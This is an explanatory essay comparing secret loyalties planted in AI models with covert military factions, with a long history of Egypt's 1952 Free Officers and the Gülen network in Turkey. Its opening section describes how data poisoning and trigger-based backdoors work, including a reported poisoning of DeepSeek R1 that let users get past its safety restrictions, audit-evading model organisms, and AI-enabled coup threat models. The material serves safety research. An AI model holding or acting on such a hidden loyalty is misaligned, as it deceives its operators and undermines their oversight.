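# Covert officer networks and secret loyalties in AI systems

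## Secret factions in states and secret loyalties in AI

An army officer can follow every order, pass every inspection and still serve a leader whom the army knows nothing about. A group of such officers can bring down a government from the inside. Since 2025, researchers have warned that an artificial intelligence (AI) model could similarly do good work for the company or ministry that runs it while advancing the interests of someone whom neither its makers nor its users have named. The researchers call this a secret loyalty, and the principal is the person, organisation or state that the model secretly serves.

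Secret factions in states have a long history. Egypt's Free Officers organised secretly within the army before taking power in 1952. Turkey's government blames the failed coup of 2016 on the Gülen movement, a religious and educational network founded by the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The Turkish state calls the movement FETÖ and lists it as a terrorist organisation. Who directed the coup attempt remains disputed. The record on secret loyalties in AI is much thinner, consisting of some models that researchers deliberately made disloyal, a few cases of tampering, and a good deal of argument.

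### What makes a faction covert

A covert faction is a group that operates inside an institution and hides both its membership and its aim of controlling or overthrowing the government. It may be working towards a coup, an illegal attempt by people inside the state to seize executive power by force or the threat of force. A faction can exist for years without attempting one.

Mutineers differ from covert factions because they refuse orders openly, so their commanders learn at once who they are and what they want. Spies hide, but they can work alone and usually pass information to an outside power instead of trying to take over the state. Patronage networks are harder to tell apart from covert factions. Their members find one another jobs, protect one another and often keep quiet about it, and most of them may only want a career. Only a shared political aim distinguishes a covert faction from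 such a network, and that aim is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe. A small group inside a large network can also have an aim that most members don't know about. Much of the argument over the Gülen movement concerns this distinction between a patronage network and a covert faction.

### How a model acquires a hidden behaviour

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. In pre-training, developers start with random weights, run text through the model, compare its prediction with the word that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. They repeat this over trillions of words and word fragments, many of them from the public internet. In post-training, developers use smaller and mostly private collections of example answers and of grades that people or other models have given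 to the model's own attempts. They adjust the weights to make whatever scores well more likely.

The result is a file that a developer can copy onto as many computers as the developer can afford. Every copy starts out identical. The developer can also make a new model by training this one further, which is known as fine-tuning.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with advanced models, point out that a malicious change to ordinary software is a piece of code that a security tool can flag. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, so a planted behaviour is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, and there is no separate line of code to find.

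Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. An outsider can attempt it by leaving text where a developer is likely to collect it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. After that, in 2025, users could get around the model's safety restrictions. Post-training data is harder to reach, so tampering with it usually takes an insider.

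The best-studied product of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden rule in a model that links a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour. The attacker adds training examples in which a certain phrase or random string comes just before the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the ordinary examples unchanged. The model then learns both patterns. It behaves normally without the trigger, so a test that omits the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. Triggers can also be visual. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until its camera picks up a particular marking, and then fails to engage the target.

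### Loyalty without a loyal self

A secret loyalty benefits a particular actor, which a backdoor need not do. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Their summary of the work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

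A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. "Disposition" here means only a regularity in what the model does. The word "deliberately" excludes some undisclosed leanings. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said that it had not intended this, and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of its origins. If that account is right, Grok had an undisclosed lean towards Musk that nobody had planted, so it was not a secret loyalty. A planted lean could look the same from the outside, so finding out whether someone put it there on purpose requires evidence about the people and records behind the model.

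*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several forms the regularity can take. A model might promote the principal's interests at other people's expense. It might do much better work, or drop its usual restrictions, when a task appears to come from the principal. Or it might flatter the principal and trust the principal's word more than the evidence warrants. In principle, a tester can look for any of these by giving the model the same request twice, changing only who asks or who benefits, and comparing the answers.

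A model is not loyal to a principal just because it shares the principal's goals. The same essay gives the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare and a model that promotes animal welfare for its own sake. A loyal model would change its behaviour if the principal stopped caring about animal welfare, but this model would not.

A reader commenting on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) objects that the concept of loyalty is difficult to apply to applications built on language models, because they lack the continuity that humans have. An officer who joins a conspiracy remembers joining, and the next day he is still the same man, with the same friends and the same fear of arrest. A model in its basic form begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Thousands of copies may be running at once, and an operator can delete any of them or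 restart a conversation from an earlier point. It is unclear which copy or conversation would be the loyal one.

The behavioural definition does not require a model to have a self. A model's weights stay the same across conversations and copies. If they make the model favour a principal in a certain kind of situation today, they will tend to do so tomorrow in every copy, though no copy remembers anything. Lamerton and Roger (2026) took this behavioural approach in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned models of three sizes to take actions that favoured a principal under specific conditions. Researchers call these model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a flaw in order to study it.

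The objection keeps some force where a loyalty has to support a plan. A conspirator who waits years for the right moment remembers the plan, but a model with no lasting memory would have to reach the same decision afresh each time from its current input. Models that work as agents often keep notes and files between sessions, which supplies part of the missing continuity but also leaves a written record that an overseer can read. The lack of a continuing self is therefore a reason to doubt that a model could conspire over time in quite the way an officer does, but not a reason to think secret loyalties impossible.

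### Two scales

Some loyalties require much more of a model than others, and Kwon and colleagues sort them on two scales. The first, activation breadth, is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects behaviour. At the narrow end, the loyalty has one activation condition, the signal or situation that triggers it, such as a password. At the broad end, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal. The second scale, action-space breadth, is how freely the model chooses what to do. The model can be limited to a single predetermined act, such as inserting a particular flaw into a program, or it can choose whatever would serve the principal best.

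A fixed-trigger backdoor is narrow in both respects. It resembles a sentry whom plotters have paid to unlock one gate when he hears a code word on the radio. The sentry doesn't need an opinion about who should govern the country, and he can't help the plotters if their plan changes and they need a different gate opened.

The opposite case is what Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, calls a non-password secret loyalty, in which a model pursues a hidden goal all the time, with full strategic awareness and no trigger. The human counterpart is a staff officer who has believed in the hidden leader for years. He has no standing instructions. He sits on promotion boards, hears things, and decides for himself when a favour is worth the risk. Joe Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, lists the abilities a model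 would need to do the same, none of which the sentry's backdoor requires. The model would have to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the danger of detection, and choose an action that fits the circumstances.

Mixed cases also exist. A password might activate a loyalty that the model then pursues using its own judgement. This is the closest match to a human sleeper agent, who lives an ordinary life until a message arrives. (AI researchers also use "sleeper agent" for models with simple fixed triggers, which causes some confusion.) In the reverse case, a coding model might judge whether each project seems bound for a rival government and, if so, insert the same flaw every time.

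Researchers disagree about how a basic backdoor differs from a sophisticated loyalty. For Banerjee and Aarne, the main difference is the model's capability, and the method of attack may be identical. Poisoned data that produces a crude bias in one model could produce scheming in a more capable one. Kwon instead distinguishes them by whether the attacker specifies a behaviour or a goal. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, experiments on backdoors give an early look at the more serious threat, but if Kwon is right, they may provide little evidence about it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can build broader loyalties at all, so for now the experimental evidence is strongest for basic backdoors and weakest for sophisticated loyalties.

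### Where the comparison comes from

AI researchers have themselves compared secretly loyal systems to human infiltrators. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the report that did most to set out the danger, says that such a system would be "like a human spy", appearing to serve the institution while working for somebody else. The report uses the phrase twice but does not develop the comparison. A footnote limits the term "secret loyalty" to strategic cases, in which a system reliably and flexibly pursues its true controllers' interests, and sets aside "trojans", another name for backdoors.

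Davidson and colleagues say little about past conspiracies. Their report does not mention Egypt or Turkey. It notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and it names three past coups, in Gabon, Dahomey (now Benin) and Ghana, to show how small a force can carry out a coup. Ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. These examples come from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Davidson and colleagues do not use them to ask how plotters recruited one another or stayed hidden.

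Later writers have mostly compared a disloyal AI to a single infiltrator. Banerjee and Aarne describe a subverted model as "akin to a sleeper agent", and Banerjee mentions human sleeper agents mainly to argue that defenders have better tools against machines. The AI literature thus includes comparisons to spies and sleeper agents, along with a general fear of a coup. The comparison with networks of officers goes further than these works do, and they offer no evidence for it.

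The comparison with a faction is still useful because a model runs as many copies, whereas a spy is one person. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one secretly loyal system, or of varied systems that secretly loyal AI researchers had designed. Such a workforce would be closer to a faction than to a spy in numbers and reach, but its make-up would differ from both. A faction's members join one at a time, each for his own reasons, and each has his own chances to talk, quarrel or lose his nerve. Identical copies have no such differences at the start. Researchers disagree mainly about whether this makes AI loyalties more dangerous than human conspiracies or easier to stop.

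Testing the comparison means following a loyalty through each stage, starting with how a faction recruits a member and how an attacker puts a disposition into a model's weights and keeps it there through later training.

The difficulty of detecting disloyal officers depends largely on the base rate, the share of officers who are disloyal. When that share is very low, even a fairly accurate test will accuse more innocent officers than guilty ones. AI developers face a similar problem when they look for secret loyalties in a model. They can run a black-box audit, which examines only the model's inputs and outputs, or a white-box audit, which also examines its internal workings.

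The last stage is activation, when the leader needs the secretly loyal officers or AI systems to act. Officers have stayed home on the night of a coup, and the trigger meant to activate an AI's loyalty can fail. Governments that could not find every plotter have also kept rival armed forces so that none could seize power alone, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Davidson and colleagues similarly advise governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers.

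## Egypt's Free Officers, from founding to coup

Egypt in the 1940s had a king, an elected parliament and a British garrison strong enough to overrule both. The Free Officers, who came from the army and the air force, wanted to end this arrangement. In July 1952 their troops seized Cairo in a few hours, and three days later King Farouk sailed into exile. Their leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was a 34-year-old lieutenant colonel whom few Egyptians had heard of.

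Much of what historians know about the group comes from its own members, who began writing after their coup had succeeded. Their accounts conflict, and one member, Anwar Sadat, who later became president, contradicts himself. In *A Historical Mystery* (2015), the editor of The Middle East Journal lists four versions that Sadat published in the 1950s, a fifth from 1978, and further retellings in a party magazine. He suspects that they mix truth with self-justification and invention. Foreign diplomats and intelligence analysts who wrote at the time had less reason to embellish but knew much less about the group.

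### Grievances

On 4 February 1942, British troops and tanks surrounded Farouk's palace while the British ambassador made him choose between abdicating and appointing a government led by the Wafd, the largest nationalist party. Farouk gave in. The Egyptian army did nothing, and many young officers felt humiliated.

In 1946 the government sent soldiers against crowds demanding that the British leave. Khaled Mohieldin, a cavalry officer who later helped found the Free Officers, went to the town of Mansura with his friend Sarwat Ukasha. In *Nasser, myself and the Muslim Brotherhood*, a chapter republished from his memoirs, Mohieldin (2012) explains how they avoided firing on anyone. They told their commander that the troops could not deploy until the police chief stated in writing that he had lost control of the town. The chief would not admit this in writing, so the soldiers sat idle for about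 six weeks without anyone refusing an order.

Egypt's defeat in the 1948 Arab–Israeli war made the officers angry at their own generals. The CIA's *The Military Coup in Egypt* (1952), a memo from the day of the coup, traced the discontent to an arms scandal that Egypt's censors had failed to hide. Two senior generals, Haidar and Farid, were reportedly involved. Resentment in the army and among the public forced the government to replace them, but King Farouk quietly reinstated them once the controversy had died down, which gave the officers a reason to blame him too.

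### Sworn to the Brotherhood

Several future Free Officers first experienced secret organisation in a network run by the Muslim Brotherhood, a mass religious and political movement under Hasan El-Banna that was seeking allies in the army. In late 1944 an officer named Abd El-Munim Abd El-Rauf introduced Mohieldin to Nasser. A little later he took Mohieldin and a colleague, Usman Fawzi, to a tea garden at the zoo to meet Major Mahmud Labib, who talked about the nation in somewhat religious terms. Mohieldin learned only afterwards that Labib ran the Brotherhood's military wing. Fawzi guessed this on the way home and never went to another of Labib's meetings.

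The group that formed around Labib met in private homes. The regulars included Nasser and four others who would later sit with him and Mohieldin on the Free Officers' ruling committee. By Mohieldin's account, two officers were fully committed to the Brotherhood, while most of the rest were looking for a direction. Nasser suspected that the Brotherhood wanted officers only as tools. He kept asking why a movement with half a million members and four thousand cells was not calling strikes against the British occupation. Mohieldin kept asking for a programme. El-Banna answered that any programme would please some people and anger others, and that he did not want to lose anyone.

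El-Banna then tried to bind the two doubters more tightly by bringing them into the Secret Division, the Brotherhood's armed branch. Nasser and Mohieldin repeated an oath of total obedience to him in a completely dark room, with their hands on a Quran and a gun. They then trained with weapons near Helwan, where the two professional soldiers knew more than their instructors. Both had drifted away by 1947, though Mohieldin could not name a specific day when they left.

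He wrote this decades later as a man of the left, long after Nasser had crushed the Brotherhood, so he had reasons to make the oath sound hollow. The drift is easier to believe, because Nasser later built a separate organisation and kept the Brotherhood from controlling it. For a while, El-Banna had little control over two men in the army who had taken the oath.

Communists were courting the same officers. Fawzi kept lending Mohieldin books on economics and social questions, and by 1947 he had joined a communist organisation called Iskra. Mohieldin read the books eagerly, which set him apart in a circle that supposedly belonged to the Brotherhood.

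### A committee without a membership list

Historians disagree about when the Free Officers began. Some choose the British ultimatum of 1942 and others the war of 1948, according to Ali E. Hillal Dessouki's *Free Officers, Egypt*. In the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Memoirs of the First Palestine War*, Nasser described members of a "Constituent Committee" meeting at his house in 1948 to decide who should volunteer for Palestine and who should stay in Cairo. The founding cell is usually dated to the second half of 1949, when Nasser gathered Mohieldin, Abd El-Rauf, Kamal El-Din Husayn and Hasan Ibrahim. All five had belonged to the Brotherhood's circle of officers.

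The earlier date may refer to a group of friends who trusted one another, and the later one to a committee with a purpose. Nasser also had a motive to favor the earlier date. He claimed that the group's leaflets had given the first warning of the scandal over defective arms, which could only be true if the group existed before the scandal broke.

The Free Officers recruited through friendship and shared service. Abd El-Rauf had brought Mohieldin in by introducing him to people one at a time, and Nasser remembered comrades coming up to him stealthily in 1948 to whisper their plans. Nasser also met many younger officers while teaching at the military academy. The memoirs cover these encounters more fully than they cover any rule for choosing recruits, and there may not have been a strict one.

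The Free Officers did not require members to share a doctrine. Youssef Seddik, an infantry officer in his early forties, already belonged to a communist organisation, the Democratic Movement for National Liberation, when the group approached him in 1951. Kamal El-Din Husayn leaned towards political Islam. According to Dessouki, the only thing resembling a common ideology was a list of six principles: an end to British domination, to feudalism and to the political power of foreign capital, and the establishment of social justice, a strong army and a healthy democracy. An Islamist, a communist and a liberal could all accept these principles, which did not specify who would govern until that democracy was established.

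The members worked in cells and sections, each with its own function, under a committee that Nasser headed. By 1952 the committee's core was nine men: two lieutenant colonels, four majors and three air force officers, all aged between 29 and 35. They admitted no civilians. Individual members had ties to parties and movements outside the army, but Nasser believed the group could succeed only from an independent base within the army. Abd El-Rauf, who wanted to attach the group to the Brotherhood, had left the committee by 1952.

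The Free Officers kept no membership list, and people moved in and out of the group. Dessouki dates the first attempt at a list to the 1970s, when President Sadat decided to give the Free Officers a special pension. The lack of a list meant police could not seize one, but it also makes every estimate of the group's size partly guesswork.

Leaflets let the group address the whole officer corps without revealing its members. Sources also disagree about when the leaflets began. Dessouki dates the first, *The Army Gives Warning*, to 1945, four years before the usual date for the founding cell. Other accounts date the first leaflets signed "Free Officers" to around 1950. An earlier circle may have written the 1945 text, and the Free Officers may have later claimed it as their own.

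The committee also lacked a leader the public would accept, because its members were too young and too junior. They looked for a senior officer and settled on General Muhammad Naguib, who was 51 and had been popular with the troops since the Palestine war. Naguib gave them a respectable name and drew attention away from Nasser. In the memo of 23 July, the CIA's analysts called Naguib "the leader of the revolt" and did not mention Nasser or the Free Officers. The Guardian also wrongly credited Naguib as the author of the coup in its report of 24 July, which The Arabist's *That was then* reproduces.

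### What the authorities knew

The palace knew that officers might plot. According to the historian Rami Ginat, Ali Mahir, a politician close to King Farouk, had set up his own "secret officers' organisation" in the 1940s to thwart such plots. Farouk also had a private intelligence channel through Yusuf Rashad, a royal physician. Sadat, a friend of Rashad's, later claimed to have misled him about the Free Officers, but Sadat often rewrote his own past, so the claim needs other evidence.

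Nasser came close to exposure in 1949. A member of the Brotherhood had assassinated the previous prime minister, and the new one, Ibrahim Abdel Hadi, was hunting the movement's allies. He summoned Nasser and questioned him about secret activity among officers. Nasser denied everything. Abdel Hadi let him go, by the usual account because he was reluctant to act harshly against an officer in front of the army's chief of staff, who was in the room. Nasser did not yet have much to confess, as the founding cell only met a few months later.

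In January 1952 the Free Officers risked publicly backing Naguib for president of the Officers' Club in Cairo against General Hussein Sirri Amer, the king's choice. Naguib won. That month Nasser and a few companions also ambushed Sirri Amer's car, but missed him and escaped. Dessouki dates the club vote to early summer, perhaps because the quarrel over the result dragged on. The CIA's memo describes Farouk trying to force a favourite into the club and backing down when the army objected.

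The palace learned from the election how many officers disliked its candidate, but not which of them were conspirators, because an officer could vote for Naguib without belonging to any secret group. Foreign intelligence services also kept hearing of plots by communists, the Brotherhood and various groups on the right and left, so a rumour about restless majors was one among many.

The British did no better, despite their garrison and decades of experience in Egypt. On 13 July, ten days before the coup, their chargé d'affaires sent London the embassy's forecast for the following months. Mohamed Saad Abdel Hafiz (2020), in an Arabic article whose title translates as *British Documents Fail to Predict the Flood That Swept Egypt on the Night of 23 July*, concludes that none of the embassy's experts foresaw the coup.

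By then the palace may have known more than the embassy did. In *EGYPT*, a 1955 profile in Time, Nasser recalled learning in July that a purge of officers was coming. "We knew that they had our names," he told the magazine. Nasser had a motive to say this, because it made his coup look like self-defence, but the fear seems to have been real, since the group changed its plans because of it.

Even if the king had the names, partial knowledge of the conspiracy was of little use without commanders whom the rest of the army would follow against it. The arms scandal had discredited the generals who would have had to order the arrests, and the king had already backed down once in the dispute over the club. In July, two governments fell within three weeks. One of the prime ministers, Hussein Sirry, wanted to calm the army by making Naguib minister of war, and resigned when Farouk refused.

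### The night of 22–23 July

The Free Officers first considered killing King Farouk and his courtiers, using fifteen teams of three officers each, according to Nasser, whom Time quotes. They abandoned the scheme at the last moment because it was too complicated. Nasser added that a failed attempt would have hurt the country and that a successful one might have brought chaos. The officers then planned to take control of the army, then of the country, and then remove the king.

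According to The Friday Times, a Pakistani weekly, the officers had planned the coup for 2–3 August. On 19 July they heard that the palace had a list of men to arrest, and they brought the coup forward by almost two weeks.

The coup was so rushed that Nasser spent the evening of 22 July going from house to house to give his officers the order and persuade them that they were bound to succeed. At 11 p.m. a contact in intelligence told him that the palace knew about the plot and asked whether to call it off. Nasser told Time that he had refused because the wheel was already turning. The story flatters him, but other accounts agree that the plot leaked that night. The army's senior commanders also heard about it, and several went to headquarters to organise a response.

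Youssef Seddik accidentally wrecked their plans by setting out from the Hikestep camp with his motorised column about an hour early, apparently because of a garbled message. Near the Qubba bridge, his men came across Nasser and another leading member, Abdel Hakim Amer, driving in civilian clothes. In the popular version, the soldiers arrested both men and held them until Seddik recognised them as his leaders, but The Friday Times describes only a meeting. Seddik then went on to headquarters, took the building and arrested the commanders inside. Had he left on time, he would probably have found the garrison on alert. Nasser admitted in a speech ten years later that the coup would have failed without Seddik.

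Accounts differ on who the arrested chief of staff was. The Friday Times names Hussein Sirri Amer, who had lost the club election. The CIA's memo identifies General Farid as chief of staff and reports that he and Haidar, the commander in chief, were under arrest. The memo is the better evidence because it was written the same day.

Sadat, who was responsible for communications, missed the start of the coup. He had come back from Sinai by train that day because it was imminent, but when nobody met him at the station, he took his family to the cinema. He got home around 11 or midnight and then joined the others. The Middle East Journal finds that accounts differ on who went with him and which film they saw. The journalist Mohamed Hassanein Heikal, who disliked Sadat, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that he had started an argument at the cinema to give himself an alibi. The coup went ahead without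 him, which suggests either that his part was not essential or that the plan did not depend on everyone turning up.

By early morning, troops under Free Officers and their supporters held the army headquarters, the airports, the radio station, the telephone exchange and the main roads and bridges. Aircraft circled the city from six o'clock. About an hour later, Sadat read out the first announcement in Naguib's name, blaming bribery for the defeat in Palestine and telling Egyptians that the army had chosen new commanders from its own ranks.

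The coup took very few men. The only available figure, about 3,000 soldiers and 200 officers, comes from VPM's *The Winds of Hate* (2009), a popular narrative that puts the coup in the wrong month, so it gives little more than a sense of scale. Most of the army was elsewhere and stayed there. Cairo offered so little opposition that it fell like "a ripe mango", a phrase quoted in McMillan's *Cairo* (2016). Alexandria and the garrison town of al-Arish followed a day later.

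Several local circumstances help explain why units outside the plot joined it or stood aside. The generals who could have ordered a counter-attack were under arrest, and many officers outside the group shared its complaints. The demands were also modest at first. The Guardian reported that the aim was to purge the high command and political life, and nobody announced that the king had to go. By that evening Farouk had confirmed Naguib as commander in chief and appointed a prime minister acceptable to the army, Ali Mahir, whose own secret organisation had existed to prevent such a coup. From then on, a royalist officer who obeyed the new commander was also obeying the king.

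Farouk accepted the first demands, but on 26 July Mahir brought him an ultimatum to abdicate in favour of his infant son and leave Egypt by six that evening. Farouk signed the abdication and sailed from Alexandria. Dessouki judges that the plan was neither well thought out nor tightly integrated, and that it succeeded through coincidence and luck. That seems right, given Seddik's mistimed column.

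### American contacts

The officers feared the British army more than their own. Britain had troops in the Suez Canal Zone and had shown in 1942 that it would use force in Cairo. At three in the morning, before they fully controlled the city, the Free Officers sent the British embassy a message through David Evans, the American air attaché. They called the coup a purely internal matter and warned that they would resist any intervention, according to Azmy's *King Farouk and the Wafd's Relations with the United States* (2015).

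The choice of messenger has contributed to a long argument about whether the Americans knew of the coup in advance. *The United States' Role in the Early Days of the Egyptian Revolution* (2009) describes a heated debate among scholars and writers. At one end of the debate is VPM's narrative, in which an American named Eichelberger used money to buy influence with the officers, and Kermit Roosevelt of the CIA offered Nasser economic aid in return for stability. But in that narrative the meeting with Nasser takes place in Farouk's old office, so the bargain, if it happened, came after the coup. The historian Lloyd Gardner, whom Bob Feldman quotes on The Rag Blog, sees some evidence of CIA involvement "or at least a friendly nod" and calls the agency's role a mystery.

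Specialists in the period are more cautious, and Azmy summarises three of them. Joel Gordon found that nobody could establish direct American complicity with certainty. Jon Alterman concluded that the embassy had not been behind the coup but quickly supported the officers afterwards. Abdel Wahab Ahmed emphasised that Washington pressed London from the first hours not to intervene. American support after the coup is well documented. Farouk telephoned the American ambassador, Jefferson Caffery, repeatedly on the 23rd to plead for foreign help. Caffery gave him no false hopes, and three days later he saw the king off safely at the dock.

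The CIA's memo of 23 July slightly weakens the case that the Americans knew of the coup in advance, because it identifies the figurehead as the leader. This evidence is not conclusive, since the memo came from an office that reported on current events, and colleagues running a secret operation would not necessarily have told that office about it. The safest reading is that the Americans helped the coup survive, but whether they helped prepare it remains unproven.

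### The split of 1954

The officers had promised to restore sound parliamentary life. They asked a small group of lawyers to recommend a new constitutional system with civilian parties, but dismissed the group when the discussions led nowhere, according to a reference article from EBSCO. In January 1953 the officers dissolved the parties and announced a three-year transition.

In August 1952, weeks after the coup, the new rulers hanged two workers who had led strikes at Kafr el-Dawwar. Seddik sat on the Revolutionary Command Council, the officers' governing body, and opposed the executions. He resigned in February 1953 and went to Switzerland. When he returned secretly that August, his former comrades arrested him.

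Naguib was a harder problem. The officers had recruited him for his reputation, but he became president and prime minister and began to want the power that came with those offices. He was also far more popular than Nasser. In February 1954 Nasser's supporters put Naguib under house arrest. On the 27th the Irish diplomat Josephine McNeill asked Egypt's chargé d'affaires in The Hague whether the turn of events made him uneasy, and he admitted that it did (*Confidential report from Josephine McNeill to Seán Nunan*, 1954).

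Mohieldin then broke with his friend Nasser, with whom he had once sworn obedience to El-Banna. Mohieldin believed that the officers could not govern without Naguib, so he ordered Naguib's release, and Naguib came back. Nasser responded by removing officers who had sided with Mohieldin, and the council sent Mohieldin abroad on a trade mission. Nasser became prime minister and left Naguib as a figurehead.

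The Brotherhood had expected a share of power because so many of the new rulers had attended its meetings. In late 1952 the officers openly supported its candidates in student elections at Cairo University, but the alliance did not last. In October 1954 a gunman from the Brotherhood shot at Nasser during a speech in Alexandria and missed. Nasser's government banned the movement, arrested thousands of its members and hanged several. In November the government accused Naguib of conspiring with the Brotherhood, and, as Time reported that week, two officers walked into his palace office without an escort and told him he was finished. Joel Gordon's *Nasser's Blessed Movement* (1992) describes these years as the period when a military junta consolidated its rule by suppressing its rivals.

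The disagreements behind these quarrels were there from the start, because Nasser had recruited Islamists, communists and nationalists. Each member knew what he wanted to remove, but secrecy had given them good reasons not to argue about what should replace it. The Free Officers had a leader for the conspiracy but had not agreed on whom they would serve once it succeeded, whereas a secretly loyal AI, as researchers define it, has a principal from the moment someone builds the loyalty in. Seddik, whose early start had saved the coup, tried to form an alliance with Naguib in 1954 and spent a year in a military prison after Naguib fell.

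## The network blamed for Turkey's 2016 coup attempt

Turkey's government blames the coup attempt of 15 July 2016 on a religious movement with millions of followers, led by an elderly preacher in Pennsylvania. The movement's civilian organisers supposedly guided officers from outside the army, whereas the Free Officers admitted no civilians and took orders from one of their own.

Egypt's plotters won and wrote memoirs, but Turkey's went to prison and have since spoken mostly to interrogators or in their own defence. The government used the coup attempt to justify a purge of more than 150,000 people, so it has a great deal to lose if its account is wrong, and the movement's exiles have as much to lose if that account is right.

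### Schools and older brothers

Fethullah Gülen came from Erzurum in eastern Turkey. By the 1970s he was a state-employed imam in the west of the country who was good at persuading small businessmen to pay for schools. *The Good the Bad and the Gulenists* (2016), an essay by the journalist Aslı Aydıntaşbaş for the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at its height his movement had more than 1,000 schools in 170 countries, and that its members ran newspapers, a bank and a business association. Estimates of its wealth ranged from $15 billion to $25 billion. Salaried followers gave it 5 to 20 per cent of their income every month. The schools taught ordinary subjects, often very well, and FBI inquiries into those in the United States found no sign of religious indoctrination.

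The network's more private side began at weekends, when students met in homes known as *ışık evleri* to pray and listen to recordings of Gülen's sermons. Each group had a mentor, called *abi*, or older brother, who helped the students with coursework and housing, and later with finding a job or even a wife. In return he expected obedience and secrecy. Current and former members said they chose what to study in consultation with their mentor, and not necessarily with their parents.

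The mentoring continued after the students began their careers. Every province had an "imam", the movement's term for a senior organiser, and eventually every state institution had one too. An institution's imam could come from outside it, so a senior police officer might report to a civilian. Followers in the army reportedly did not know their older brother's real name. Aydıntaşbaş cites a CNN Türk broadcast for this detail. It aired in August 2016, a few weeks after the coup attempt, when Turkish television rarely contradicted the government.

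Secrecy alone does not prove a plot. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, banned religious orders in 1925, and later governments treated them as a threat. The orders survived by going underground and by steering followers into government jobs, where they could ward off reprisals. A devout officer in the 1980s had good reason to hide his prayers whether or not he wanted to overthrow the government.

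### Followers in the police and the army

The earliest evidence from inside the army dates from 1986, when it expelled dozens of cadets whom it suspected of loyalty to Gülen, according to Al Arabiya's *Turkish investigators call it the ultimate long game*. That year the magazine Nokta reported how an older follower had coached teenage military students. "Grit your teeth and hide yourselves until you are staff officers," he told them. He also told them to pray only with their eyes and promised that Turkey would be in their grasp by the 2000s. Butler and Friedman (2016), two analysts of Turkey who retold the story in Foreign Affairs, note that Nokta was firmly Kemalist (supportive of Atatürk's secular nationalism). Neither the magazine nor the army was neutral, but both acted thirty years before the coup, so neither could have been shaping a story to fit it.

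In a taped sermon, Gülen told followers to move "in the veins of the system" unnoticed until they had reached all the centres of power. ECFR dates the sermon to the late 1990s, and Al Arabiya dates it to the 1980s. Gülen said people had misinterpreted him. Advice to keep a low profile would suit a persecuted minority, but he also told his listeners to wait until they held all the power of the state, which self-protection doesn't require.

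The army tried to remove his followers in the 1980s and 1990s. The Supreme Military Council, which decides promotions and dismissals, expelled suspected followers twice a year. Butler and Friedman call this a crude instrument that undoubtedly missed many followers and may have caught some innocent men.

Turkey's interior minister said that by the end of 2013, 77 of the 81 provincial police chiefs sympathised with Gülen. This is one of the least trustworthy figures on the police, because his government had just fallen out with the movement and was replacing police officers. The American ambassador Eric Edelman is a more reliable source. *Understanding the July 2016 Military Coup* (Kardas and Balci, 2019) quotes a confidential note of April 2005 in which he told Washington that the movement had placed hundreds of adherents in the police and judiciary. Edelman wrote it years before the quarrel,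 for readers who had no stake in it.

The allegation about leaked exams is harder to assess. The authorities alleged that the movement's supervisors helped followers cheat in the tests for government jobs. Hanefi Avcı, a former police chief who had investigated the movement, said that once inside, followers promoted and protected one another and eliminated opponents. Avcı later went to prison and could reasonably blame the movement for it, but he had published a book about the movement beforehand, so a grudge over his imprisonment cannot explain the accusation.

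Defectors' accounts are better evidence of the movement's ambition than of any coup plan. Ahmet Keleş broke with Gülen after 1997, when the generals forced out Necmettin Erbakan, Turkey's first Islamist prime minister, and Gülen sided with the generals. "Power was more important to him than religion," Keleş said in an interview reproduced in New Turkey's *Ahmet Keleş*. He wrote Gülen a letter of complaint, and Gülen expelled him. Keleş had been out of the movement for nearly two decades by the time of the coup attempt, so he could not say who ordered it.

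This evidence makes it very likely that the movement had placed many followers in the police and courts and some in the army, and that these followers hid their affiliation. But the evidence fits a patronage network with a strong sense of mission about as well as it fits a covert faction planning a coup.

### The trials that emptied the upper ranks

The Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the 2002 election under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, taking a parliamentary majority with 34 per cent of the vote. The party distrusted the army and the secular establishment, as did the Gülen movement, which already had people in the bureaucracy. *The Causes of the Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Friedman, 2016) describes the two as natural allies, although Kardas and Balci argue that they were wary of each other from the start.

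The army's expulsions stopped under the new government. İlker Başbuğ, who commanded the armed forces from 2008 to 2010, claims that the military did not dismiss a single Gülenist between 2002 and 2010. He also says that he warned Erdoğan that the threat would one day turn on him, and that Erdoğan told him he was exaggerating. Başbuğ said this after the coup attempt had made it look prescient, and after the government's former allies had put him in jail. The AKP itself placed Gülenists in high positions in the police, the judiciary, the military schools and the intelligence agencies, as the political scientist Ümit Cizre pointed out in a 2016 article for MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East.

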